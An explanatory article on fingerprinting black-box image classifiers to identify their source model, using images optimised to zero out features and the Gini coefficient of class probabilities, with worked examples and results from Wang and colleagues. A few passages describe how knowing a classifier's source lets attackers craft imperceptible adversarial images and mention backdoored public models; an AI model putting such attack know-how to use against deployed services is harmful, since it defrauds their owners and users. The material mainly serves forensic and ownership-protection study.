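# Identifying the source model of a suspect classifier with fingerprints and the Gini coefficient

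## What it means to identify a classifier's source

Identifying a classifier's source means working out, from the classifier's answers alone, which earlier model its builder started from. A classifier is a program that assigns an input, such as a photograph, to one of a fixed list of classes. Training an accurate one from scratch takes many labelled examples and a lot of computing, so many builders start from a model that someone else has trained, with or without permission. The finished classifier often runs on its owner's servers behind an API, an interface that accepts inputs and returns answers, so outsiders cannot inspect its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. They have only black-box access, which means they can choose inputs and see how the classifier responds.

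A service that recognises five kinds of flower might be built on any of seven public image models: VGG-Face, VGG16, VGG19, ResNet50, InceptionV3, Inception-ResNetV2 and MobileNet. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2018) worked with these seven in *With Great Training Comes Great Vulnerability*. They also built such a flower classifier by following a Google Cloud tutorial that puts a new final layer on InceptionV3. InceptionV3 has 48 layers, and its training took two weeks on eight graphics processors with about 1.28 million labelled images. The flower classifier reached 89.3% accuracy without repeating that training.

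In this case, InceptionV3 is the source model, the flower service is the suspect, and the seven public models are the candidate pool. Transfer learning builds a new model from the layers of an old one, and papers on it call the source the teacher and the suspect the student.

### Features, logits and class probabilities

An image classifier of this kind passes an image through a series of layers, each of which turns the numbers it receives into new numbers. For tracing purposes one division matters. Everything before the final layer computes the features, a list of numbers that describe the image. The final layer then turns the features into one score per class:

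z = W · T(x) + b

Here x is the image, T(x) is its list of features, W is a table of weights with one row per class, and b holds one constant per class, the bias. The scores in z are the logits. They can be any size and either sign, so most classifiers convert them with the softmax function, which raises e to the power of each logit and divides by the total:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The results are the class probabilities, which are all positive and sum to 1. Suppose the classifier gives a photograph the logits 4, 1, 0, 0 and −1 for the five flower classes. Softmax turns these into probabilities of about 0.915, 0.046, 0.017, 0.017 and 0.006, and the class with 0.915 is the top label. Adding the same constant to every logit would leave the probabilities unchanged, so the probabilities determine the logits only up to an additive constant.

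The final layer receives only T(x), so two images with identical features get identical probabilities, whatever W and b are. This makes it possible to trace copied feature layers through an API. An investigator with a copy of InceptionV3 can compute its features locally and design images whose features have a chosen property. If the suspect classifier computes the same features, they will have that property there too, even if the investigator knows nothing about the suspect's final layer.

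### What a suspect can inherit

The simplest derivation is an exact copy, in which the suspect inherits every weight and the source's list of classes. A thief may alter the copy, for instance by pruning it (deleting weights that contribute little), storing the weights at lower precision, or compressing each image before the network processes it. In *FBI*, Maho, Furon and Le Merrer (2022) call these altered copies variants and count only those that lose less than 15% of the original's accuracy, since a thief wants a copy that still works.

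Transfer learning keeps less of the source because the builder replaces its last layer. The builder copies all the other layers, adds a final layer with one output per new class, and trains on a new and usually much smaller dataset. The builder can freeze some or all of the copied layers, leaving their weights unchanged during training. If all of them are frozen, the suspect computes exactly the same features as the source, and only W and b are new. Even then, the source's classes and the boundaries between them are gone. Wang and colleagues tested this with adversarial examples, which are images with small changes calculated to make a classifier err. They calculated the changes against the complete source models, including the final layer, and fewer than 0.3% of the images fooled the suspects.

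Instead of freezing all the copied layers, the builder can fine-tune the suspect by continuing to train some or all of them. The suspect starts with the source's weights, but its features drift away from the source's as training continues. How far they drift depends on how many layers the builder unfreezes, how long training lasts and how large its steps are.

Which route a builder takes depends on the task and the data. Wang and colleagues trained classifiers for four tasks by each route and measured their accuracy:

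| Task (source model) | All copied layers frozen | Some frozen | All fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 faces (VGG-Face) | 98.55% | 98.00% | 75.85% |
| 1,000 irises (VGG16) | 88.27% | 88.22% | 81.72% |
| 43 traffic signs (VGG16) | 62.51% | 96.16% | 94.39% |
| 102 flowers (ResNet50) | 43.63% | 92.45% | 95.59% |

Freezing did best on faces, where the old and new tasks are similar. It also suits small datasets. When Wang and colleagues cut the face data from 90 images per person to 50, the fully frozen version kept 97.69% accuracy, while a version with two fewer frozen layers fell to 19.1%. The flower result that favors fine-tuning applies to only one source model. With VGG16 as the source, a fully frozen classifier for 102 flowers reached 82.25%. An investigator therefore cannot tell from the task alone whether a classifier was frozen or fine-tuned, and has to treat this as unknown.

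Extraction copies a classifier's behaviour without copying its weights. The copier sends inputs to the source, records the answers and trains a new model to reproduce them. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) showed that a simple source can be copied with few queries. A logistic regression, a classifier with no hidden layers, has d + 1 unknown numbers if its inputs have d components. Each answer with an exact probability gives one linear equation in those unknowns, so d + 1 queries are normally enough to solve for all of them. The paper reports recovering a digit classifier completely from Amazon's prediction service in 70 seconds, with 650 queries. Deep networks are harder to extract. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, reports a finding that exact extraction is impossible, and that the copier can instead obtain a different model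 that performs about as well. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) calls this the substitute model, and its closeness to the original its fidelity.

A substitute tends to inherit the source's answers, perhaps including some of its mistakes, but it computes its own features and may have a different architecture. There is no particular reason to expect an image designed around InceptionV3's features to work on it. Extraction is also not always theft. Training a small model on the outputs of a larger one is called distillation, and Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes this as a legitimate and widely used method when laboratories apply it to their own models.

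### Two questions an investigator can ask

The maker of InceptionV3 might ask whether the flower service's classifier is derived from their model. Answering this yes-or-no question is called verification, and much of the research focuses on it. *Fingerprinting Deep Neural Networks for Ownership Protection* (2026) and *LiteGuard* (2026) both describe an owner who queries a suspect model and then decides whether it is a pirated version of the owner's model or an independently trained one.

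An investigator with no model of their own to defend has the wider task of identification, or finding which of these seven models, if any, is the source. Maho and colleagues define the result as either the name of a known model or, when there is too little evidence, no decision. They also distinguish cases where the suspect is certain to be among the models the investigator knows, so elimination is enough, from cases where it may be an unknown model, so the best-fitting candidate can still be wrong. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *Teacher Model Fingerprinting Attacks Against Transfer Learning*, allow for this by returning a null answer when the best candidate fits poorly.

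A classifier may also have more than one source. In *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models*, Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) point out that a model can descend from a second model that itself descends from a third, and they criticise methods that pick only the best match. Their work concerns language models, but image classifiers can descend from one another in the same way.

Running a separate verification test on each of the seven candidates to identify the source raises the chance of a false match. If each test wrongly matches an unrelated candidate 5% of the time, and the errors are independent, a suspect that derives from none of the seven has a 30% chance of matching at least one.

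### Fingerprints and watermarks

Both questions require a way to distinguish a model and its descendants from all other models. A fingerprint does this for a model that is already trained, using a set of inputs and their expected answers. In *IPGuard*, Cao, Jia and Gong (2019) divide fingerprinting into two functions, one that extracts the fingerprint from the source and one that checks it against the suspect. They want a fingerprint to be robust, so that it still matches after someone modifies the copy, and unique, so that it does not match unrelated models. These aims conflict. A clear photograph of a sunflower, for example, is robust because it will get the same answer after almost any retraining, but it is not unique because every competent flower classifier will give that answer.

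A watermark, by contrast, is added during training. The owner might include abstract images with arbitrary labels in the training data and later check whether a suspect model gives them the same labels. This changes the model. Cao and colleagues cite a case in which 20 watermark images lowered accuracy by half a percent in a classifier trained on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs used to train many public image models. Watermarking also can't help identify copies of a model that its owner released without a watermark.

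As the survey *Deep Intellectual Property Protection* (2023) explains, fingerprinting assumes that separately trained models will differ noticeably because their initial weights, training methods or data differ. Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024) note in *Queries, Representation & Detection* that fingerprinting, unlike watermarking, has no theoretical guarantee about false alarms. Anyone who relies on a fingerprint therefore has to measure how often it raises a false alarm.

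### How much the suspect reveals

Chen and colleagues distinguish three levels of access. At the highest level, the API returns exact class probabilities. In 2016, Tramèr and colleagues found that the services of Google, Amazon, Microsoft and BigML all returned high-precision confidence values of this sort. With exact probabilities, an investigator can use statistics such as the Gini coefficient, which measures how unevenly the suspect spreads its probability over the classes.

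At the next level, the provider returns slightly altered probabilities, usually to protect the privacy of the training data, but keeps the same class on top. Any measure computed from those probabilities is also distorted. At the strictest level, the API returns only the top label. The five-flower service would then return one of five words per query, so the investigator must draw conclusions from patterns across many queries. Some services fall between these levels and return a ranked list of the top three or five labels without probabilities. Chen and colleagues designed their method to use only the top label because such a method works at every level.

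### Who wants the answer

Model owners want to know whether someone is profiting from their work or using it for something they object to; Chen and colleagues give weapon classification as an example. In a recent case, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) issued a joint advisory accusing six Chinese companies of building their language models largely by distilling American ones.

Forensic investigators start with a public model they know is flawed and want to find the services that inherited the flaw. The model's publisher may have caused the flaw deliberately by planting a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes the model misbehave.

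Attackers want to know a classifier's source because it helps them attack a model whose internals they cannot see. Knowing that a face recogniser used VGG-Face with its layers frozen, Wang and colleagues could alter photographs imperceptibly and make the recogniser classify them as a person of their choosing in 92.6% of attempts. The same attack succeeded 1.1% of the time against a flower classifier whose builder had fine-tuned every layer. An attacker who guesses the wrong source loses only a little time, but a model owner who does so accuses an innocent company, so the owner needs much better evidence before acting. Cao and colleagues therefore treat a match as a reason to collect other evidence and perhaps to file a lawsuit.

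### The order of work

The investigator first decides which claim to test and which candidate sources to include in the pool. Testing whether a service uses InceptionV3's frozen layers requires a different fingerprint from testing whether it learned from InceptionV3's answers. The pool should list sets of weights rather than architectures, because one architecture can have several sets of weights. Google released two for InceptionV3, one in 2015 and one in 2016.

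Next, the investigator makes a set of fingerprints for each candidate. This requires only local copies of the candidates, not the suspect, and the investigator can reuse the fingerprints on other suspects. The investigator then sends the fingerprint inputs to the suspect, records its answers, and turns them into a match score for each candidate, a single number that measures how well that candidate's fingerprints fit. Finally, the investigator uses the scores to name one candidate, several, or none.

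The last step is to check the error rate on classifiers whose origins the investigator already knows. Some should derive from the candidates by the methods the claim covers. Others should be unrelated to the candidates, and the false-match rate is the share of these that the procedure still links to a candidate.

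## The Gini coefficient of a classifier's output

The Gini coefficient of a suspect's class probabilities on a single image is 0 if every class gets the same probability and close to 1 if one of many classes gets nearly all the probability. Some fingerprint images should make classifiers derived from a given source spread their probability almost evenly, and a low Gini coefficient shows that this has happened.

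The Gini coefficient comes from economics, where it describes the distribution of income and wealth. *Reasons for a translation* (Giorgi, 2005) introduces an English version of the 1914 paper in which the Italian statistician Corrado Gini proposed a "concentration ratio" for comparing very different quantities. In Gini's examples, the heart rates of 263 men, which differed little, had a ratio of 0.059, and private landholdings in the Australian state of Victoria had a ratio of 0.69.

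### Definition and worked examples

Take n scores, none of them negative and at least one positive, and sort them from smallest to largest as p₁, p₂, …, pₙ. The Gini coefficient is

G = Σᵢ (2i − n − 1) · pᵢ / (n · Σᵢ pᵢ)

Each score's multiplier depends only on its place in the order. With five classes the multipliers are −4, −2, 0, 2 and 4, so small scores pull G down and large ones push it up. Class probabilities sum to 1, which leaves only a division by 5:

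| Sorted probabilities | Weighted sum | G |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20, 0.20, 0.20, 0.20, 0.20 | −0.80 − 0.40 + 0 + 0.40 + 0.80 = 0 | 0 |
| 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.25, 0.30 | −0.40 − 0.30 + 0 + 0.50 + 1.20 = 1.00 | 0.20 |
| 0.02, 0.03, 0.05, 0.10, 0.80 | −0.08 − 0.06 + 0 + 0.20 + 3.20 = 3.26 | 0.652 |

The flower photograph with logits 4, 1, 0, 0 and −1 comes out at 0.738.

The Gini coefficient can also be read as the average gap between class scores, scaled by their mean. *Discovering the Hidden Role of Gini Index In Prompt-based Classification* (Lin, 2026) computes it by adding up the absolute differences over all ordered pairs of scores and dividing by 2n² times the mean score. In the second row of the table, the average difference over the 25 pairs is 0.08 and the mean is 0.20, so G is 0.08 / (2 × 0.20), which is again 0.20.

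Since the formula sorts the scores first, G does not depend on which class has which probability. That suits an investigator who knows nothing about the suspect's classes, but G also discards information. The output (0.15, 0.15, 0.15, 0.15, 0.40), where one class is well above the rest, has the same G of 0.20 as the evenly graded output in the table.

Signal processing uses the Gini coefficient for a similar purpose. In *Comparing Measures of Sparsity*, Hurley and Rickard (2008) looked for a measure of how concentrated a signal's energy is in a few components. Their version of the Gini formula is algebraically the same as the one above. They checked 15 measures against six requirements, four of them taken from economists' work on wealth. One requirement is that moving some of a large score to a smaller one, without reversing their order, must lower the measure. Another is that duplicating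 every score must leave the measure unchanged. Only the Gini coefficient met all six. This is weaker support for using G on a single suspect than it seems, because Hurley and Rickard concede that the duplication requirement is debatable, and they find that the Hoyer measure does equally well when the number of scores is fixed, as it is for any one classifier.

### The ceiling, and what a cut-off means

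G is largest when one class has all the probability. Every term in the sum is then zero except the last, whose multiplier is 2n − n − 1 = n − 1, so

G = (n − 1) / n = 1 − 1/n

The highest possible value therefore depends on how many classes the suspect has, and so does the meaning of any fixed value below it. Wang and colleagues suggested 0.1 as a cut-off, with lower values counting as a match. Suppose one class has probability p and the others share the rest equally. The formula then reduces to G = p − 1/n, which shows what an output exactly at the cut-off looks like:

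| Classes | Ceiling of G | Top probability at G = 0.1 | Top class compared with each other class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.600 | 1.5 times |
| 5 | 0.8 | 0.300 | 1.7 times |
| 17 | 0.941 | 0.159 | 3.0 times |
| 65 | 0.985 | 0.115 | 8.3 times |
| 1,000 | 0.999 | 0.101 | 112 times |

With two classes, G = 0.1 corresponds to a 60/40 split, so any split between 40/60 and 60/40 falls within the cut-off. A classifier that separates cats from dogs could easily produce such a split for a photograph of a teapot, because the image contains little evidence for either class. If the suspect's probability of "cat" on irrelevant images were spread evenly between 0 and 1, a fifth of those images would pass as matches.

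With 1,000 classes, an irrelevant image is less likely to meet the same cut-off by chance, since hundreds of classes would all need low probabilities at once. But the cut-off also allows one class to have 112 times the probability of any other. A single value of G therefore can't define "nearly even" consistently for suspects with different numbers of classes.

Dividing G by its maximum gives Gini's 1914 ratio, which has n − 1 where the modern formula has n and always reaches 1 at full concentration. *The Gini coefficient* (Pellegrino, 2024) traces the modern version to a 1915 note by the Italian statistician Gaetano Pietra. Only the modern version is unaffected by duplication. Splitting each class of a 60/40 output into two equal halves gives (0.2, 0.2, 0.3, 0.3), which leaves G at 0.1 but lowers the 1914 ratio from 0.2 to 0.133.

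The rescaling doesn't make cut-offs comparable across different numbers of classes either. With a cut-off of 0.1, switching to the 1914 ratio tightens the two-class limit from 60/40 to 55/45 but barely changes the 1,000-class limit. It is safer to measure the G that ordinary and irrelevant images produce for each suspect. A report of a Gini value should also state the formula, because Gini's 1912 book alone contains at least 13 formulations, according to *The origins of the Gini index* (Ceriani and Verme, 2012).

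### What leaves G unchanged and what does not

Multiplying every score by the same positive constant multiplies the top and bottom of the formula equally, so G is the same whether a service reports 0.8 or 80%. Softmax divides the exponentials of the logits by their sum, so the exponentials have the same G as the resulting probabilities.

Temperature does change G. Some providers divide all the logits by a number T, the temperature, before applying softmax, usually to make the probabilities better reflect how often the classifier is right. The flower photograph shows the effect:

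| Temperature T | Top probability | G |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.997 | 0.798 |
| 1 | 0.915 | 0.738 |
| 2 | 0.635 | 0.488 |
| 4 | 0.401 | 0.246 |
| 10 | 0.271 | 0.093 |

The top label is the same in every row, but at T = 10 the G for an ordinary photograph of a flower falls below 0.1, so the photograph would count as a match. A low temperature can cause a genuine match to be missed, because halving T roughly doubles G when the probabilities are nearly equal, which can lift G over the cut-off. If the provider discloses T, the investigator can undo the change by taking logarithms of the probabilities, multiplying by T and applying softmax again. Without T, the investigator can still compare the suspect's output on the fingerprint with its output on ordinary images, since the provider's temperature normally applies to both.

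Rounding the probabilities can raise or lower G. Rounding the flower photograph's probabilities to one decimal place gives 0.9 and four zeros, which raises G from 0.738 to its maximum of 0.8. The same rounding lowers G from 0.04 to 0 for the output (0.18, 0.19, 0.20, 0.21, 0.22). If 1,000 classes each have a probability of about 0.001, rounding to two decimal places makes every probability zero, and G is undefined because the total in the denominator is zero.

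Services that return only the top five classes create a larger problem, because filling in the missing scores with zeros can inflate G. One of Hurley and Rickard's six requirements is that adding zero scores must raise the measure. Suppose a suspect with 1,000 classes gives each of them exactly 0.001, a perfectly even output. G is correctly 0 when computed on the five returned values alone, but it becomes 0.995 if the investigator fills in the 995 missing classes with zeros.

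For a confident output the errors are reversed. If the five returned values are 0.80, 0.10, 0.05, 0.03 and 0.02, they sum to 1, so the missing classes have zero probability. G is then 0.998, whereas the five values alone give 0.652. A better method is to subtract the sum of the returned probabilities from 1 and divide the remainder equally among the missing classes. Since evening out scores always lowers G, the result is the smallest value consistent with what the service returned. If that minimum is well above the cut-off, the investigator can rule out a match.

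### Why raw logits break the range

The definition requires scores that are not negative, and logits often are. For the flower photograph the weighted sum of the logits is 22 and their total is 4, so the formula gives 22 / (5 × 4) = 1.1, above any possible ceiling. Adding a constant to all the logits leaves the probabilities as they were but moves this figure wherever one likes:

| Logits | Total | Formula's result | G of the probabilities |
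|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 1, 0, 0, −1 | 4 | 1.1 | 0.738 |
| 5, 2, 1, 1, 0 | 9 | 0.489 | 0.738 |
| 3, 0, −1, −1, −2 | −1 | −4.4 | 0.738 |

The multipliers add up to zero, so the constant affects the total but not the weighted sum. Hurley and Rickard apply their measures to magnitudes, ignoring minus signs. Doing the same here brings the first row back into range, at 0.6, but the result still depends on the arbitrary constant. An investigator who has logits should therefore convert them to probabilities first.

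Wang and colleagues define the output they measure as the score before softmax, but they call it "output probabilities" in the caption to their main figure. On ordinary test images they found Gini values from 0.648 to 0.999, with a median of 0.941. The top value and the median equal the ceilings for 1,000 and 17 classes, and some of their suspects had those numbers of classes, so these results are consistent with G computed on probabilities. But their averages for mismatched fingerprints include values of about 0.97 for a suspect with 17 classes, and G computed on 17 probabilities cannot exceed 0.941. Raw scores could produce such a value, as could the 1914 ratio. Anyone reusing their cut-off should first recompute it with a known formula on known suspects.

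### Measures that are easy to confuse with G

Machine learning has another measure with Gini's name, the Gini impurity:

impurity = 1 − Σᵢ pᵢ²

The Gini impurity is the probability that two classes drawn independently from the output will differ. Feng, Wan and colleagues (2019) used it in *DeepGini* to find test images that a classifier was likely to get wrong, reasoning that a classifier is least reliable when its probabilities are similar. They proved that the impurity has a single maximum, where all classes are equally probable. The impurity is therefore highest where G is lowest. The shared name may reflect the breadth of Gini's 1912 book, whose second part deals with variability in qualitative data (Ceriani, 2024, *Gini on mutability*).

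Entropy, −Σᵢ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, also rises as the probabilities even out, and it measures the uncertainty about the class in bits. For the output (0.02, 0.03, 0.05, 0.10, 0.80), the squares add up to 0.654, so the impurity is 0.346, and the entropy is 1.07 bits. The other five-class outputs compare as follows:

| Output | G | Gini impurity | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All classes equal | 0 | 0.800 | 2.32 |
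| 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.25, 0.30 | 0.200 | 0.775 | 2.23 |
| 0.02, 0.03, 0.05, 0.10, 0.80 | 0.652 | 0.346 | 1.07 |
| One class has everything | 0.800 | 0 | 0 |

With five classes, a Gini coefficient of 0.8 means that all the probability is on one class, while a Gini impurity of 0.8 means that it is spread equally over all five. Someone who mistakenly applied the 0.1 cut-off to impurities would accept the most confident outputs as matches and reject the even ones.

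In the second row, the step from equal shares to the graded output covers a quarter of G's range but only about 3% of the impurity's and 4% of the entropy's. Close to equality, G changes in proportion to the deviations, while the other two change with their squares. Small differences are therefore easier to see in G near equality, where a matching fingerprint should land, but noise in the probabilities also affects G more there.

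Feng and colleagues call entropy almost equivalent to the impurity. The two agree on many outputs but can rank others differently. For example, (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) is more concentrated than (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0) by impurity (0.48 against 0.50), but less concentrated by entropy (1.36 bits against 1) and by G (0.45 against 0.50). A cut-off chosen for one measure therefore has no exact equivalent in another.

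A third "Gini" describes how well a test separates two groups. The ROC curve plots the test's true-positive rate against its false-positive rate at every cut-off, and the area under the curve, the AUC, is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. *A Multiclass ROC Curve* (Giudici, Schrader and colleagues, 2025) gives the relation AUC = (G + 1) / 2, so an AUC of 0.95 corresponds to a Gini of 0.90. A high value of this Gini is desirable because it means that the test works. Computing it requires many cases with known answers, such as suspects whose sources the investigator knows, whereas the coefficient used for fingerprints needs only one output.

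Lin's Gini index applies the same formula as G to a classifier's accuracy on each class. One language model that sorted news into four topics had accuracies of 0.85, 0.98, 0.97 and 0.19, which gives an index of 0.21. The index measures how evenly accuracy is spread across classes over a whole test set, not how the model spreads its probability on any one input.

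## Fingerprinting with images that produce zero features

If an image's features are all zero, a suspect built on frozen layers has only its biases to separate the classes, so its class probabilities are nearly equal. For each candidate source, Wang and colleagues optimised images until the candidate's features were close to zero. They sent those images to the suspect and took a low Gini coefficient of its class probabilities as a sign that the suspect computes the same features.

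### Why the output becomes even

The test assumes that the builder copied all the source's layers except the last, froze them and added a single final layer. The suspect's logits are then

S(x) = W · T(x) + B

where B holds the final layer's biases. When T(x) is zero, the first term disappears for any W, so S(x) = B.

Only B now determines how even the output is. When the biases differ little, G is about half the average gap between them, taken over all ordered pairs of classes. Biases of −0.2, −0.1, 0, 0.1 and 0.2 give a G of 0.080, and biases a tenth of that size give 0.008. Wang and colleagues measured G directly by setting the features to zero in seven suspects they had built. It was below 0.011 in all seven, which corresponds to an average gap of at most about 0.02 between biases. On 100 ordinary test images per suspect, G was never below 0.648.

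A suspect with a different source computes a different T, so the same image should produce features far from zero and an uneven output. This doesn't follow from the algebra, so it has to be confirmed by measurement.

### Making the images

In its simplest form the optimisation is

minimise ‖T(x)‖₂ over all images x with pixel values from 0 to 255

where ‖T(x)‖₂ is the length of the feature list, the square root of the sum of its squares. Wang and colleagues reused the optimiser from their misclassification attack, which alters a photograph until its features resemble those of a target image. The attack minimises

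‖T(x) − t‖₂ + λ · max(d(x, x₀) − P, 0)²

Here t is the target's features, x₀ is the original photograph, and d measures how different the altered photograph looks. P is the limit on that difference, and λ sets the penalty for exceeding it. Setting t to zero makes the attack generate fingerprints. Wang and colleagues give no value of P for their fingerprints. The limit keeps an attack image from looking suspicious, so an investigator who doesn't mind sending odd-looking images can drop it to give the optimiser more freedom.

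To keep the pixels in range, the optimiser adjusts a variable w that can take any value and computes each pixel as

x = 127.5 · (tanh(w) + 1)

The tanh function lies between −1 and 1, so x always lies between 0 and 255. In the attack, Wang and colleagues ran the optimiser for 2,000 steps, which took about two minutes per image pair on one graphics processor. At that pace, ten fingerprint images for each of seven candidates would take about 140 minutes.

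The investigator should check each finished image before using it. Chen and colleagues note that rounding pixel values to whole numbers in the image file and leftover optimisation error keep the features from reaching their target exactly. They check each optimised image on the candidate and replace the ones that fail. For a zero-feature image, the equivalent check is to save the file, reload it, apply the candidate's usual preprocessing and compute T(x) again.

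How close to zero the features must be depends on W. They change the gap between the logits of classes i and j by at most ‖wᵢ − wⱼ‖ · ‖T(x)‖, where wᵢ and wⱼ are the two classes' rows in W. The investigator can't see the suspect's W, but can train a few classifiers on the candidate's frozen layers and confirm that the images give a low G on those.

### From ten outputs to one score

Wang and colleagues made ten images per candidate, computed G for the suspect's output on each, and averaged the ten values. The candidate with the lowest average is the proposed source if that average is below a cut-off. Testing seven candidates takes 70 queries.

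G has to be calculated for each output before averaging. If a two-class suspect outputs (0.9, 0.1) for one image and (0.1, 0.9) for another, each output has a G of 0.4, so the average is 0.4. Averaging the probabilities first would give (0.5, 0.5) and a G of 0, which looks like a perfect match.

Averaging also makes the score sensitive to failed images. If nine images give 0.01 and one gives 0.90, the average is 0.099, just under the suggested cut-off of 0.1. If two images give 0.90, the average rises to 0.188 and the investigator misses the match. The median would stay at 0.01 in both cases, but Wang and colleagues validated only the average.

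### Results on seven suspects

The seven suspects came from seven different sources. One recognised 65 faces, one recognised 1,000 irises, and the other five classified the same 17 kinds of flower. All had frozen layers and accuracies above 83.1%. Wang and colleagues tested every suspect with every candidate's fingerprints, which gives seven matching averages and 42 mismatched ones:

| Suspect's source | Classes | Ceiling of G | Average G, correct candidate | Average G, six wrong candidates |
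|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-Face | 65 | 0.985 | 0.004 | 0.443–0.501 |
| VGG16 | 1,000 | 0.999 | 0.011 | 0.951–0.964 |
| VGG19 | 17 | 0.941 | 0.042 | 0.912–0.941 |
| InceptionV3 | 17 | 0.941 | 0.058 | 0.818–0.846 |
| Inception-ResNetV2 | 17 | 0.941 | 0.030 | 0.715–0.743 |
| ResNet50 | 17 | 0.941 | 0.015 | 0.965–0.975 |
| MobileNet | 17 | 0.941 | 0.041 | 0.508–0.584 |

The average is at most 0.058 when the fingerprint and suspect match, and at least 0.443 when they don't. Even VGG16 and VGG19, which have similar designs, showed no sign of being mistaken for each other. Their fingerprints gave averages of 0.941 and 0.964 on each other's suspects.

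Five of the matching averages are above 0.011, the limit that Wang and colleagues found for the biases alone. In those cases, most of the remaining unevenness probably came from features that the optimiser had not quite driven to zero. Longer optimisation might therefore lower the matching scores further.

The mismatched averages depend much more on the suspect than on which wrong candidate supplied the images. For example, the VGG-Face suspect always scored between 0.44 and 0.50, and the VGG19 suspect always scored above 0.91. Each suspect seems to have its own usual G for artificial images like these, and the investigator can learn it from the candidates that don't match. A score of 0.3 would be a large drop for the VGG19 suspect but a modest one for the VGG-Face suspect.

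The median G on ordinary images, 0.941, is a poor guide to what is normal for other suspects. It mainly reflects the choice of dataset, because 500 of the 700 ordinary outputs came from 17-class suspects, and 0.941 is the highest G possible with 17 classes.

### Two versions of one architecture, and three tutorials

Wang and colleagues also tested whether the method could tell apart the two sets of weights that Google released for InceptionV3. G was below 0.075 when the version matched and above 0.751 when it didn't. The fingerprint therefore depends on the particular weights. This matters for an accusation of copying, because many builders use the same architecture independently.

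This direct evidence comes from only one pair of models, and *The Cross-Architecture Substrate* (2026) gives some reason to test more. It compares how vision models represent the same set of images and finds that similar representations reveal a model's kind, with an AUC of 0.92, but not its exact parent. Models of one kind can therefore have a lot in common across a set of images, but an image optimised against one model's weights to produce zero features may not do so in another. A useful test would include close relatives in the candidate pool, such as two training runs of one architecture.

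The next three suspects came from tutorials for popular machine-learning tools. Wang and colleagues followed the instructions and queried the resulting classifiers themselves, without testing any customer's service:

| Tutorial | Task | Source with frozen layers | G for the correct source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud ML | 5 flowers | InceptionV3 (2015) | 0.061 |
| Microsoft CNTK | 102 flowers | VGG16 | 0.0045 |
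| PyTorch | ants and bees | ResNet18 | 0.004 |

For the Google suspect, the other candidates' images all gave G values above 0.406. Wang and colleagues do not report this comparison for the other two suspects. It would have been most useful for the ants-and-bees classifier, because a two-class suspect can easily score below 0.1 by chance. Still, that classifier's G of 0.004 corresponds to a split of 50.4% to 49.6%, which is far more even than the cut-off requires.

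For the Microsoft result, Wang and colleagues had to switch the tutorial from its default, which fine-tunes every layer of ResNet18, to VGG16 with frozen layers. The method therefore identified the kind of suspect it was designed for, but not everyone who follows the tutorial will build that kind.

Wang and colleagues suggested a cut-off of 0.1 after seeing the results on the seven suspects and the two InceptionV3 versions. Among all the frozen suspects they report, matching scores are below 0.075 and mismatched scores are above 0.406, so any cut-off between those values would have sorted these cases equally well. A cut-off near the bottom of that range makes a false match less likely and a missed match more likely, which is the right trade-off for someone considering an accusation.

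Chen and colleagues later ran the zero-feature method on 42 more suspects, one for each pairing of seven source models with six datasets, which ranged from cats and dogs to 100 kinds of object. They describe their own label-only method as competitive in accuracy once its query budget exceeds 10, which suggests that the zero-feature method did well with very few queries. They gave the zero-feature method the full scores it needs, and every suspect had frozen layers and a single final layer, as the method assumes. The comparison therefore covers more tasks but doesn't test how the method performs when those conditions aren't met.

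### The averages above the ceiling

The ResNet50 suspect's mismatched averages, 0.965 to 0.975, can't be ordinary Gini coefficients because they are above 0.941, the maximum for 17 classes. The VGG16 suspect also scored above 0.941, but that is possible because it has 1,000 classes. Swapping the suspects and the candidates in the figure would make the problem worse, because all five 17-class suspects would then have impossible values.

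Wang and colleagues' bias measurement makes it unlikely that they computed G on raw logits, which is one possible explanation. When a classifier is trained with cross-entropy, the usual loss, each plain gradient step changes the biases by amounts that add up to zero. If the biases start at zero, their total therefore stays at or near zero. The Gini formula divides by that total, so raw biases would give huge or meaningless results, but Wang and colleagues found values below 0.011.

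Gini's 1914 ratio would allow 0.975, but then the highest VGG19 average and the median for ordinary images would both equal the modern formula's ceiling only by coincidence. More classes would also raise the ceiling, and Wang and colleagues did train a ResNet50 classifier on 102 kinds of flowers, for which the ceiling is 0.990. With frozen layers, however, that classifier was only 43.63% accurate, whereas all seven suspects exceeded 83.1%.

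None of these explanations fits all the numbers. According to Wang and colleagues' slides, their code, models and datasets are public, so recomputing that row might resolve it. The identification in that row doesn't depend on the answer, because the matching score was 0.015.

### What low and high scores mean

A low G for one candidate, with high values for the rest, is evidence that the suspect uses that candidate's frozen layers. High values for every candidate are much less informative. Wang and colleagues interpret them to mean that either the source is missing from the pool or the builder didn't freeze all the copied layers.

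G can also be high when the suspect's source model is in the candidate pool. This happened with two of the paper's classifiers, one that recognised traffic signs using VGG16 with only the first ten of its 16 layers frozen, and one that classified flowers using a fully fine-tuned ResNet50. G was always above 0.839 for both, so an investigator who took high values as proof of independence would have wrongly cleared them.

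There are also more mundane causes. If the service crops or compresses the images it receives, their features may no longer be near zero. The investigator may have resized the images wrongly, or the optimiser may have failed for one candidate. Checking the saved file catches failed optimisation, but not changes the service makes to an image after upload.

A high score therefore means only that the test found no sign of frozen layers from that candidate. It can rule out a claim more specific than most accusations, for example that a service runs an unmodified copy of InceptionV3's feature layers with a single new final layer and no additional preprocessing.

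### Suspects that answer evenly to any strange image

A low score is misleading if the suspect gives all classes nearly equal probabilities for any image unlike its training data. There is some reason to expect this. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) tested image and text models on eight datasets and found that predictions usually moved towards a constant as the inputs became less familiar. For an ordinary classifier, that constant was close to the mix of labels in its training data, which is even when all the classes have the same number of examples.

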